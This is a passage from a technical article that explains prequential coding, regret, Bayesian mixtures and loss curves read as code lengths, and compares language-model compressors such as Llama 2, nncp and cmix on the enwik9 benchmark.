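| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/5 | 2.32 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/6 | 0.58 | 4.91 |
| 6 | 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 | 5.39 |
| 7 | 1 | 6/8 | 0.42 | 5.81 |
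| 8 | 1 | 7/9 | 0.36 | 6.17 |

The probabilities multiply to 1/72, so the code length is $\log_2 72$, or 6.17 bits. The best fixed coin in hindsight needs 4.35 bits. The difference of 1.82 bits is the regret. For a code with distribution $Q$ and a family of models $p_\theta$, it is

$$\text{regret}(x) = -\log_2 Q(x) - \min_\theta \left[ -\log_2 p_\theta(x) \right]$$

Regret compares a code with the best member of a chosen family on the actual data, so we can compute it without assuming that a true distribution exists, whereas excess loss compares a model with the unknown source of the text. Regret is negative if the code predicts better than every member of the family.

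Laplace's rule gives a shorter code length than a two-part code that first encodes the number of heads and then the flips. The number of heads has nine possible values, so encoding it takes 3.17 bits. Encoding the flips with the 7/8 coin takes another 4.35, for a total of 7.52. The second part wastes bits by reserving codewords for sequences with any number of heads, although the first part has already ruled out all but the eight sequences with exactly seven. Picking one of those eight takes only 3 bits, which would reduce the total to 6.17, the same as under Laplace's rule. The rule gives each possible number of heads a probability of 1/9 and divides it equally among the sequences with that number, so the product of its predictions is 1/72.

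No code can have zero regret on every sequence. For eight flips, the probabilities that the 256 possible sequences get from their own best coins add up to 4.245, but the probabilities in a code can't add up to more than one. So every code has a regret of at least $\log_2 4.245$, or 2.09 bits, on some sequence. Dividing all 256 probabilities by 4.245 gives a code with this same regret on every sequence. Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that this method gives the smallest possible worst-case regret.

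Laplace's rule does better than that on the example but worse on eight heads in a row. It gives that sequence a probability of 1/9, so its regret is 3.17 bits. Adding 1/2 instead of 1 to each count reduces that regret to 2.35 bits but lengthens the code for the example slightly, to 6.26 bits.

### Plugging in and averaging

There are two common ways to build a learning rule from a family of models. A plug-in predictor finds the parameters that best fit the data so far and predicts as if they were the true ones. A Bayesian mixture gives each model a prior weight, raises the weights of models that predict well, and predicts with the weighted average of all the models' predictions.

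The simplest plug-in predictor fails on the eight flips. After three heads, the best-fitting coin always lands heads, so the predictor gives tails a probability of zero. The fourth flip is tails, so the loss is infinite. Adding made-up data prevents this, and Laplace's rule does it by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail.

For a mixture with prior weights $w(\theta)$, let $Q(x_1,\ldots,x_t)$ be the weighted average of the probabilities that the models give to the first $t$ items. The mixture's forecast for item $t$ is $Q(x_1,\ldots,x_t)$ divided by $Q(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$. When we multiply the forecasts, everything cancels except the last numerator, so the total code length is

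$$-\log_2 \int p_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_n)\, w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

If each model in the family treats the items as independent draws, their order doesn't affect $p_\theta$, so it doesn't affect the integral either. Statisticians call items modelled this way exchangeable. Laplace's rule is the mixture of all possible coins with equal prior weight, and for seven heads and one tail the integral of $\theta^7(1-\theta)$ from 0 to 1 is 1/8 − 1/9, or 1/72, wherever the tail falls. If the tail came first, its loss would be 1 bit instead of 2.32, and the losses on some of the heads would rise by the same amount in total.

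Plug-in predictors have no such guarantee. In the nine-coin example, one such predictor starts with the fair coin and then always uses the coin that best fits the flips so far. The table compares it with an equal-weight mixture of the same coins and with the two-part code.

| Code built on the nine coins | Tail comes fourth (bits) | Tail comes first (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 5.94 | 7.15 |
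| Mixture | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| Two-part | 7.56 | 7.56 |

The plug-in code is the shortest in one order. In the other, it is a full bit longer than the mixture, because after an opening tail it gives heads a probability of only 0.1. The mixture is never longer than a two-part code with the same weights because, as Grünwald explains, it adds up the contributions of all the models, while the two-part code uses only the largest contribution.

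Mixtures need more computation, though. For a neural network, the integral runs over every possible setting of billions of parameters, which nobody can calculate. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) interprets two existing families of methods for training networks on a stream of data as approximations to the mixture and plug-in codes. Ordinary language model training, which changes one set of parameters a little at each step, is closer to a plug-in predictor, so the order of the training texts can change the total code length.

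### How fast the regret grows

For many families with $k$ parameters, the regret after $n$ items is about

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n \ \text{bits}$$

In the two-part code, each parameter needs a precision of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which takes about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. In the prequential code, the same figure comes from adding up the extra loss on each item. After $i$ items, the squared error of an estimated average is typically $\sigma^2/i$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single item. For the families that Grünwald and de Rooij study, the extra loss on the next item is about half the squared error divided by $\sigma^2$, which is $1/(2i)$ nats. Over $n$ items, this adds up to about $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$ nats, or $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits.

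Most of the regret therefore comes early. For one parameter, it is about 5 bits after a thousand items and 10 after a million, so the first thousand items add about as much as the next 999,000. With 700 heads in 800 flips, Laplace's rule has a regret of 5.1 bits on top of the best coin's code length of 435 bits.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* gives the formula for independent data that come from a member of a fixed, well-behaved family. The best-fitting parameters must also stay away from the edge of their range. On a run of $n$ heads, the best-fitting probability of heads is 1, which is at the edge, and the regret of Laplace's rule is $\log_2(n+1)$. For a thousand flips that is about 10 bits, while the formula gives about 5.

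If the source lies outside the family, the extra length of a plug-in code is no longer guaranteed to grow as $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$ nats. Grünwald and de Rooij proved that, for one-parameter families such as the Poisson distributions, the expected extra length grows as $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$ multiplied by the variance of the real data over the variance of the closest model. Poisson distributions model counts and have a variance equal to their average. If the variance of real counts is three times that of the closest Poisson model, the extra length grows three times as fast. If every count is 4, the plug-in estimate is exact after the first item and the extra length stops growing. Two-part codes and mixtures keep the $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$ rate under mild conditions.

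Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, showed that a better estimate doesn't solve the problem as long as each forecast must be a member of the family. The coin family is the exception, because any source of independent flips is a coin. They also showed that the problem can be solved by modifying the forecasts slightly so that they fall just outside the family. A mixture does something similar without any adjustment. For example, with bell curves of fixed width, its forecast is a slightly wider curve, to allow for uncertainty about the average.

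With a suitable prior, mixtures also come close to the best possible worst case. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) proves that variants of a prior named after Harold Jeffreys achieve this worst case in the limit of long sequences. The rule that adds 1/2 to each count of heads and tails is the mixture with Jeffreys' prior. Exponential families are a large class that includes coins and bell curves. For smooth families not in this class, the mixture must again include distributions slightly outside the family to achieve the best worst case.

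These results don't give a reliable estimate of the extra code length for a language model. For seven billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 140 billion bits, or 0.14 bits per token. But no model in the family generates English exactly, tokens aren't independent, and Grünwald warns that the formula is generally valid only when the number of parameters $k$ is much smaller than the number of tokens $n$. The parameters are also redundant, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers therefore have to measure a network's sequential code length.

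### What it costs to include a predictor

A simpler bound on mixtures needs none of these conditions. Take any list of predictors $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ and give each a prior weight $w_j$, with the weights adding up to at most one. Since a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them,

$$-\log_2 \sum_j w_j\, p_j(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 p_j(x) - \log_2 w_j$$

for every sequence $x$ and every predictor on the list. The mixture's code is longer than the best predictor's by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's weight. An equal mixture of two language models needs at most one bit more than the better of them for the whole text, however long it is. With a million equally weighted predictors, the cost is at most 20 bits.

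In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic complexity theory, extended this idea to a mixture of every computer program that makes predictions, giving a program $l$ bits long a weight of $2^{-l}$. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most one by the Kraft inequality. On any text, the mixture's code is then at most $l$ bits longer than the code based on any one program's predictions, where $l$ is that program's length. No computer can evaluate the sum over all programs exactly, so the mixture is an ideal rather than a working compressor.

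In these terms, a trained language model is a very long program, because its billions of parameters are part of it. A program that starts with an untrained network and trains it on the text so far is much shorter, because it contains only instructions. If the instructions take 100 kilobytes, they add at most 800,000 bits to the total, compared with 112 billion bits for the seven billion parameters.

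### Two ways for a language model to learn from a text

A language model can learn from earlier text in two ways. In the first, the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed and the context grows. The forecast for token $t$ is $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, and the model adapts only through the tokens in its context window, such as a character's name from a page earlier. In the second, the model trains on data in sequence and its parameters change. If $\theta(x_{<t})$ stands for the parameters after training on the earlier tokens, the forecast is $p_{\theta(x_{<t})}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.

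Models with fixed parameters and models that learn as they go both make prequential forecasts, because each forecast depends only on the earlier tokens and on what the encoder and decoder agreed in advance. If the parameters are fixed, the two sides must agree on the architecture and the trained $\theta$, so the summed loss is only the second part of a two-part code. If the parameters change, the two sides agree on the architecture, the initial parameters and the training procedure, and the summed loss covers everything except the program that specifies these.

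Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the second arrangement with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice divides the data into blocks to avoid the computation of retraining the network after every item. She encodes the first block with the untrained network. Bob decodes it, trains his copy of the network on it exactly as Alice trains hers, and uses the trained network to decode the next block. He can train on the decoded blocks as many times as he likes, since he already has them. At the end he has the data and can reproduce the trained parameters, although Alice never sent them.

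The regret therefore corresponds to the bits that encode the parameters in a two-part code. The comparison is loose, as Yang and colleagues point out, because Alice's message encodes only data. They prove that the expected regret is an upper bound on a certain description length of the trained parameters, provided the network ends up fitting its training data almost perfectly. A language model trained on a large body of text doesn't meet that condition, since much of its loss remains.

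A program can implement Laplace's rule either way. One program could store no counts and recount the heads in the whole record before each flip, as a language model with fixed parameters rereads its context. Another could keep two running counts and update them after each flip, like a network in training. Their forecasts and code lengths are identical, so by the weak prequential principle they should get the same score. A neural network makes different forecasts in the two cases, but the sum of its losses is a code length in both.

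In ordinary training, the parameters stay fixed within a step while the context grows from token to token, and the parameters change between steps. The loss on a batch of new text, computed before the update, is the number of bits needed to encode that batch. Losses on a second pass through the same text are lower, but they don't count towards the code length because the receiver already has the text.

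The total code length also doesn't reflect anything the network later forgets. He and Lin measure forgetting as the rise in an old item's code length after the parameters have changed. A network trained on French and then English may end up worse at French, but this doesn't lengthen the prequential code for the whole stream, because the receiver decoded the French with the parameters the network had at that time.

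## What does a training run's loss curve say when it is read as a code?

A loss curve plots a language model's loss on each training batch against the number of tokens processed so far. It typically starts near the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 15 bits per token for a vocabulary of 32,000, then drops steeply and flattens out. Engineers mostly care about where the curve ends, but in a run that goes through the data once, the area under the whole curve is the length in bits of a lossless code for the training set.

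### The area under the curve

In each training step, the computer calculates the loss on batch $B_j$ with the current parameters $\theta_{j-1}$ before it changes them to $\theta_j$, as a prequential code requires. Adding up the batches gives

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_j \sum_{x \in B_j} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{j-1}}(x)$$

Each batch is a thin rectangle on the plot. Its width is the number of tokens and its height is the average loss per token, so its area is the number of bits that encode the batch. If the loss is in nats, the area must be multiplied by 1.443 to give bits.

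*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of texts within a batch doesn't affect the total code length, because the model codes them all with the same parameters. The order of the batches does affect it, although with randomly shuffled data it only adds noise. Large batches tend to lengthen the code, because the texts in one batch can't help to predict one another.

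The receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model, so *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses the area under the loss curve as an upper bound on their combined complexity. The bound holds however many parameters the model has.

### What spoils the reading

Only losses from the first pass over the text count toward the code length, because after that pass the receiver already has the text. Extra training on old batches can still shorten the code, but only if it happens before a new batch is encoded.

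The loss on each batch must also be computed before the model updates on that batch. A loss computed afterwards is lower, but the receiver would need the batch itself to reproduce those predictions.

According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the loss on a batch before the model trains on it is effectively an estimate of the loss on test data. Duplicated documents can make this estimate too low. If a web page appears twice, the receiver can still decode the second copy, but it may take far fewer bits than unseen text would. Changing the mixture of texts during the run can also make the curve a misleading measure of progress. If a run starts with program code and ends with poetry, the curve can rise while the model improves at both.

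To decode the data, the receiver must be able to replay the training exactly. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) suggests that the sender and receiver agree on a random seed, a number that fixes every "random" choice, such as the network's starting values. In large runs on many processors, a seed may not be enough, because the processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round differently. The area under the loss curve of such a run is still a good estimate of the code length for a reproducible run, but nobody could decode a file made from the original run.

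### A trillion tokens

Suppose that the loss after $T$ tokens is a floor plus an excess that shrinks as a power of $T$:

$$\ell(T) = E + cT^{-a}, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

The average excess over a run of $D$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{D}\int_0^D cT^{-a}\,dT = \frac{1}{1-a}\,cD^{-a}$$

which is $1/(1-a)$ times the final excess. With $a = 0.25$ and a final excess of 0.3 bits per token, the average is 0.4. Over $10^{12}$ tokens, the code is therefore $10^{11}$ bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, longer than it would be at the final loss throughout. The formula is absurd at the very start, where it gives the first token an excess of 300 bits, but the first million tokens together add only about 13 million bits.

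Most of the extra bits come early, with 41% in the first tenth of the run and 88% in the first half. Their total grows more slowly than the data, as $D^{1-a}$, so ten times as many tokens would give 5.6 times as many extra bits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* reaches the same conclusion from the Chinchilla scaling law and describes the extra bits as the information content of the model.

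Suppose two sender-receiver pairs each transmit a fresh trillion tokens from the same source. One pair already has the final parameters, and the other starts with an untrained network and trains it along the way. The first pair needs $10^{11}$ fewer bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. Sending seven billion parameters at 16 bits each would take 14 gigabytes.

It is less clear that these bits are stored in the model. Blier and Ollivier interpret the gap between the prequential code and the final model's loss as the information that the parameters contain about the data, while *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls this interpretation a heuristic. A model with one billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits. If its loss followed the curve above, most of the $10^{11}$ extra bits could not be in its parameters and would reflect how slowly it learned. A better training method might reach the same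 parameters with fewer extra bits.

The area also depends heavily on the last stretch of the curve. Developers often reduce the step size towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. If that lowered the final loss by a further 0.05 bits per token, the area above the final loss would grow by half, though the total code length would hardly change. The area doesn't measure how far the loss has fallen, either. A network that dropped from 15 bits per token to its final loss in the first few batches would have learned a great deal, but the area would be almost zero.

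### Sending the labels of 60,000 digits

Blier and Ollivier were the first to show that the prequential code works well for modern neural networks. They tested it on image classification, where the sender and receiver both have the images and the sender transmits only the labels. They used the training sets of MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Without learning, each label in either dataset takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits.

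Alice sends the first few labels with this uniform code. She sends the rest in increasingly long blocks, encoding each block with a network trained on all the labels already sent. The table gives the code lengths in thousands of bits.

| Code for the labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
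| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures count only the parameters, so the full codes would be longer. Even networks shrunk for small devices took more bits than sending the labels directly. The prequential code used 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10.

The variational code, which goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993, replaces each parameter with a range of values, so that Alice sends it only as precisely as necessary. Training then minimises the total code length directly. On MNIST the variational code was more than five times as long as the prequential one (the paper's text gives its length as 24.1 instead of 22.2), and on CIFAR-10 it was twice as long. Blier and Ollivier suggest possible reasons, such as poor optimisation or too simple a family of ranges, but do not settle on one. Under textbook assumptions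 the two-part, mixture and prequential codes have nearly the same length, but deep networks usually satisfy none of these assumptions.

Large networks can memorise randomly assigned labels, so high training accuracy is a poor sign of learning. No code can compress such labels by much. There are fewer than $2^k$ bit strings shorter than $k$ bits, so at most about one random labelling in a thousand has a code ten bits shorter than the uniform one. Memorisation can therefore be detected from the length of a prequential code, even when training accuracy is high.

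Large networks also predict badly when they have few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network beat the uniform code on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000. Switching between models as the data accumulate, or between copies of one model that stop training at different times, reduces this early loss.

### Estimating the area cheaply

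Retraining from scratch for every block takes a lot of computation. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) instead kept training one network on each new batch while replaying old examples (*Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*). Several replay streams go through the stored data in order, and each occasionally jumps back to the start at random, so that the network trains on all the old examples about equally often. An example's loss counts toward the code length only when the example first arrives.

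They also adjusted the network's confidence during training. For each new batch, they first added its loss to the total, then used the batch to update a single number that makes all the predictions more or less confident, and only then trained the network on it. This adjustment takes almost no computation.

With these and other improvements, the MNIST labels took 3.0 thousand bits instead of 4.1 thousand, and the CIFAR-10 labels took 31.9 thousand instead of 45.3 thousand (converted from the paper's nats). Retraining from scratch did better only on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, and only with the largest computing budgets. The researchers suspect that networks trained continuously find it harder to reach the best final parameters. The shortest code and the best final model may therefore call for different training methods, which is another reason to be careful about equating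 the area under the loss curve with what the final network contains.

### What the area shows that the end point hides

Two models can end at the same loss after learning at different speeds. Bornschein and colleagues made images by overlaying a red, a green and a blue handwritten digit, and labelled each image with the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks that used only the red channel were no better on unseen images than networks that used all three. But the red-only networks had code lengths about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter, because the others used their first 2,000 examples to learn to ignore the green and blue digits.

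Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used the area above the final loss to predict which features a network will rely on. If a colour cue takes 200 bits to learn and leaves a loss of 0.6 bits per label, while the shape of a digit takes 2,200 bits and leaves 0.4, the shortest total code uses colour for up to 10,000 labels and shape after that. Marty and colleagues estimated these quantities for colour, shape and a small watermark in altered MNIST images, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, and real photographs don't separate as cleanly into features, but the correlation is good evidence that the area measures something about how complex a rule is for a given learner.

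Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed the same method in 2020 for probing, which tests whether a property such as a word's part of speech is easy to extract from a language model's internal activity. A probe that reaches high accuracy after a few examples gives a shorter code than one that needs thousands, even if their final accuracy is the same. Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho studied datasets in 2021 by checking whether an extra piece of information shortens the code for the labels.

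### Fine-tuning and excess description length

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Donoway and colleagues want to know whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or only brings out an ability that it already had. For $n$ examples, they define the excess description length as

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

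where $L_{\text{preq}}$ covers only the first pass through the data, $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters at the end of all training, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on held-out examples. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss the model family can achieve instead of the final test loss. In the trillion-token example, if the floor is that lowest loss, the surplus is 50 gigabytes and the excess is 12.5. The final model's remaining 0.3 bits per token make up the difference. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for a real task, whereas anyone with the training log and a test set can compute the excess.

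The choice of test loss over training loss matters most when a network memorises. If it memorises 60,000 random labels, its final training loss is close to zero, so its regret is at least about 199,000 bits. But it has learned nothing that helps on new examples, so its loss on new random labels is no lower than 3.32 bits each and the excess is about zero. The excess can be negative if the network ends up confidently wrong.

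Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is never negative on average, assuming that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that no update, on average, makes predictions on new data worse. Very large training steps or training for too long can violate the second assumption.

Their toy models show what the quantity measures. If a learner is undecided between 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input, then a "yes" label gives a loss of 10 bits, and that single label identifies the rule. A pretrained model that already has the right rule among a few candidates needs even fewer bits to identify it, which may be why a handful of examples can bring out a hidden ability. But a rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits, however much work it took to learn.

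A fine-tuned model may also learn the form of an answer before its content. If every training answer begins "The answer is", the loss on those words is high at first and then vanishes. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer. They designed these cases to be easy to analyse, and they leave measurements on real models to a companion paper.

### Regret and generalisation

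Yang and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on the training data, $\hat L$, so they need no test set. The remainder is the regret against the final model, and their theorem makes precise in what sense it contains the parameters. Let $X$ be the images, $Y$ the labels and $\theta$ the trained parameters. Any code needs at least the entropy of the labels on average, so the expected $L_{\text{preq}}$ is at least $H(Y \mid X)$. Now assume that the trained network gives its training labels at least the probability they would have for someone who knew only the images, the trained parameters and the training method. The expected $\hat L$ is then at most $H(Y \mid X, \theta)$, and subtracting gives

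$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L] \;\ge\; H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, \theta)$$

The right side is the number of bits that knowing the parameters saves in encoding the labels. If training is deterministic, it is also the entropy of the trained parameters given the images. The regret is therefore an upper bound on a real description length, but only in expectation and only if the assumption holds. Nobody can check that assumption directly for a deep network.

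Language models don't normally meet the assumption, because too much of their training loss remains. In the trillion-token example, if the floor is the entropy of the text, the model would also have to memorise enough of the text to save the last 0.3 bits per token.

Yang and colleagues tested the regret on 540 networks for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100, which differed in depth, batch size and other settings. They compared it with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. The best earlier measures reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors. The correlations on CIFAR-100 were similarly strong, but three networks that had barely learned their training data had a negative regret, which can't bound a description length.

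However, part of this correlation follows from the definitions. Adding and subtracting the test loss gives

$$L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L = \text{EDL} + n\,(L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}})$$

so the regret contains the generalisation gap in loss, multiplied by the number of examples. What the experiment adds is that the other term did not swamp the gap across hundreds of networks, so that a training log alone could rank them.

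Yang and colleagues also derive a formal guarantee about test errors, but the version for training without randomness always allows errors on every test example, because its proof needs too many bits to encode which examples fell into the training set. The case for regret as a sign of generalisation therefore rests on the experiments, which all used one type of image network. The researchers name language models as a direction for future work.

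### Learning within one context

Each point on a language model's loss curve averages the loss over token positions within the training sequences. OLMo 2 1B trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and Scheibner and colleagues point out that its training loss is proportional to the average code length over all those positions. The loss falls over the course of a sequence, partly because earlier text makes later text easier to predict and partly because the model can adapt to the kind of data it is reading, which researchers call in-context learning.

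Delétang and colleagues plotted the compression rate along sequences of 2,048 bytes, averaging over 100 sequences each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech. In most cases the rate fell quickly with length, and Chinchilla 1B, a language model with one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on all three at every length. Chinchilla had trained on text, so its improvement on pixels and sound is strong evidence that it learned their statistics from the context. Classical compressors such as gzip also adapt to the file they are compressing, but more slowly, and the Python program that runs one is tiny compared with Chinchilla.

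Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, formalise the parallel between in-context learning and training. Suppose a context contains a small dataset, such as input-output pairs. The frozen network acts as the learning algorithm, and its internal activity after the first $t-1$ examples acts as the model fitted to them. The summed loss over the context is then the prequential code length of the dataset. Pretraining minimises this sum over many contexts, so it favours networks that learn from few examples.

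Elmoznino and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks, including fitting lines and sums of sine waves. Some networks were trained to predict the next example, as usual, and others with the same architecture were trained to predict an example already in the context. With short contexts, the second group fitted the noise and predicted new examples worse, but with long contexts the two groups did equally well. A network trained with the loss on only the later half of each sequence also had a longer code, because it had not been trained to predict from just a few examples.

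The best possible learner of this kind is a Bayesian mixture of the tasks in pretraining, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. A network trained on flips of coins, with every bias equally likely, should therefore follow Laplace's rule. It would keep the count of heads in its activations, without changing its parameters.

Real networks only approximate this ideal mixture. Elmoznino and colleagues cite experiments in which networks matched it on simple tasks such as noisy linear regression. In others, a network trained on a wide range of tasks behaved as if it weighted them more equally than the training data did. A network's limited size can also push it towards a cruder method. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that the code-length view covers these cases too, because the summed loss is a code length whether or not the predictions come from a mixture.

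A low training loss also doesn't guarantee a short code for a new kind of data. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was tested on a task based on the game Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden code from clues about earlier guesses. Its loss was far higher than that of a small network trained on many such games, which learned from the examples in its context. It was even higher than the loss from ignoring the guesses and predicting each clue by its frequency so far. A separate network trained conventionally, by updating its parameters on the examples, did worse than the small network with few examples but better with many.

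Learning from context and learning through parameter updates can work together on one stream. In *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024) trained a Transformer on 37 million photographs, in the order they were taken, to predict each one's location. The network conditioned on its most recent examples and also updated its parameters as it went, with the summed loss as the objective. When it learned everything from scratch, it averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 37% for the best earlier methods. With fixed image features from a standard pretrained network, it reached 59%, and a version without access to earlier examples reached 19%. Freezing the parameters at different points in the stream showed that updates mattered most near the beginning but were still improving the predictions after ten million photographs.

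## How close do working compressors come to the length the loss predicts?

A compressed file can be almost exactly as long as the summed loss if the same computer encodes and decodes the text and already has the model. Valmeekam and colleagues' LLaMA-7B coder produced output about 0.1% longer than the summed loss. Most working compressors do worse, usually for reasons other than arithmetic coding. The model takes up space, programmers round its probabilities and split the text into pieces to save time, and two computers running the same model can compute slightly different probabilities.

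### Counting the model

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues reported two compression rates for each compressor they tested. The raw rate is the compressed size divided by the original size. The adjusted rate adds the model's size, at two bytes per parameter, to the compressed size before dividing, as in a two-part code. Their main test file was enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006.

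| Compressor | Model size | Raw rate (%) | Adjusted rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | negligible | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | negligible | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 6.4 MB | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 GB | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Llama 2 7B shrinks the file to 89 MB, about a quarter of gzip's output, but its parameters take up 14 GB. Ordinary compression barely shrinks parameters. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on those of a 38-million-parameter Transformer, the output was 92% of the original size.

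The raw rates also depend on what the model has learned to predict. The 3.2-million-parameter Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of photographs and recorded speech. Chinchilla 70B, trained mostly on text, compressed both. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla's rates as 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech, but the results table gives 48.0% and 21.0%. The higher figures are safer to cite because they agree with the table's adjusted rates. Either pair is better than the best rates of PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%), the standard lossless formats for images and sound.

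### How much text offsets a model

A large model makes sense as a compressor only if there is enough text to spread its size over. Suppose a model of size $M$ has a raw rate $r$, and a rival program of negligible size has a rate $g$. For $S$ bytes of text, the two totals are equal when

$$M + rS = gS, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = \frac{M}{g-r}$$

Counting its 14 GB of parameters, Llama 2 7B would need to compress about 60 GB of similar text to overtake gzip, from 14/(0.323 − 0.089). To overtake LZMA2, it would need about 100 GB. Chinchilla 70B would need about 580 GB to overtake gzip. It would need about 21,000 GB to overtake Llama 2 7B, because its extra 126 GB of parameters lower the raw rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

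These thresholds assume that the raw rate stays the same on the additional text, which is optimistic because the models had probably trained on Wikipedia. At a raw rate of 11%, Llama 2 7B would need 66 GB to match gzip and 117 GB to match LZMA2.

The same reasoning gives a best model size for each amount of text, since an extra parameter helps only if it saves more bits than it takes to store. When Delétang and colleagues trained small Transformers of several sizes, the adjusted rate on each test file fell and then rose as the model grew, and the best size was larger for larger files.

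Tsai (2026), in *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling*, reached an adjusted rate of about 18% on enwik9 using pretrained models with longer contexts and parameters stored in fewer bits, without further training. At that rate, the parameters and the compressed text together take about 180 MB. If the text needs at least the 83 MB it takes under Chinchilla 70B, the model can have at most about 200 million parameters at four bits each.

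### Compressors that train on the file

An online compressor does not have to count trained parameters in its compressed length, because it trains its model on the stream as it codes. Its output is therefore a prequential code, and decoding needs only that output and the program.

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors by the total size of compressed enwik9 and a zip file of the decompressor. The table shows some results as of 25 March 2026. The times are only a rough guide because they come from different machines.

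| Program | Total size (bytes) | Time to compress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 2.8 days | 7.6 GB |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 7.2 days | 31 GB |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | 3.1 days | 8.8 GB |
| xz 5.2.1 | 197,368,568 | 1.6 hours | 6 GB |
| gzip 1.3.5 | 322,630,796 | 1.7 minutes | 1.6 MB |

The leader, nncp, is a Transformer that Fabrice Bellard designed to learn from the file itself. Its compressed text and 0.6 MB decompressor together take up 10.7% of the original size, or 0.86 bits per byte, which is only a fifth more than the compressed text alone under Llama 2 7B. cmix combines the predictions of more than 2,000 small models with those of a recurrent neural network. Tsai's 18% is better than xz's result, but more than fifty programs in the benchmark have smaller totals.

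Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Delétang, sponsors the Hutter Prize, a contest on the same file. In April 2026 the contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll had set in September 2024 with fx2-cmix. This is slightly higher than the figure in Mahoney's table because the contest counts the compressor as well as the decompressor.

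The Hutter Prize rules allow 10 GB of memory and no GPU. The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 50 hours on the contest's own machine. The memory limit alone rules out cmix. Because programs may not read outside data, a pretrained language model would have to fit inside the 110 MB together with the compressed text.

Under a time limit, faster code leaves time to run a better model. A later entry, *cmix-obias*, sped up the fx2-cmix family of programs by 76% and used the time saved for a larger recurrent network. It also includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained parameters. Its documentation records an exact decoding of the whole file but gives neither a total size nor a decision on the prize.

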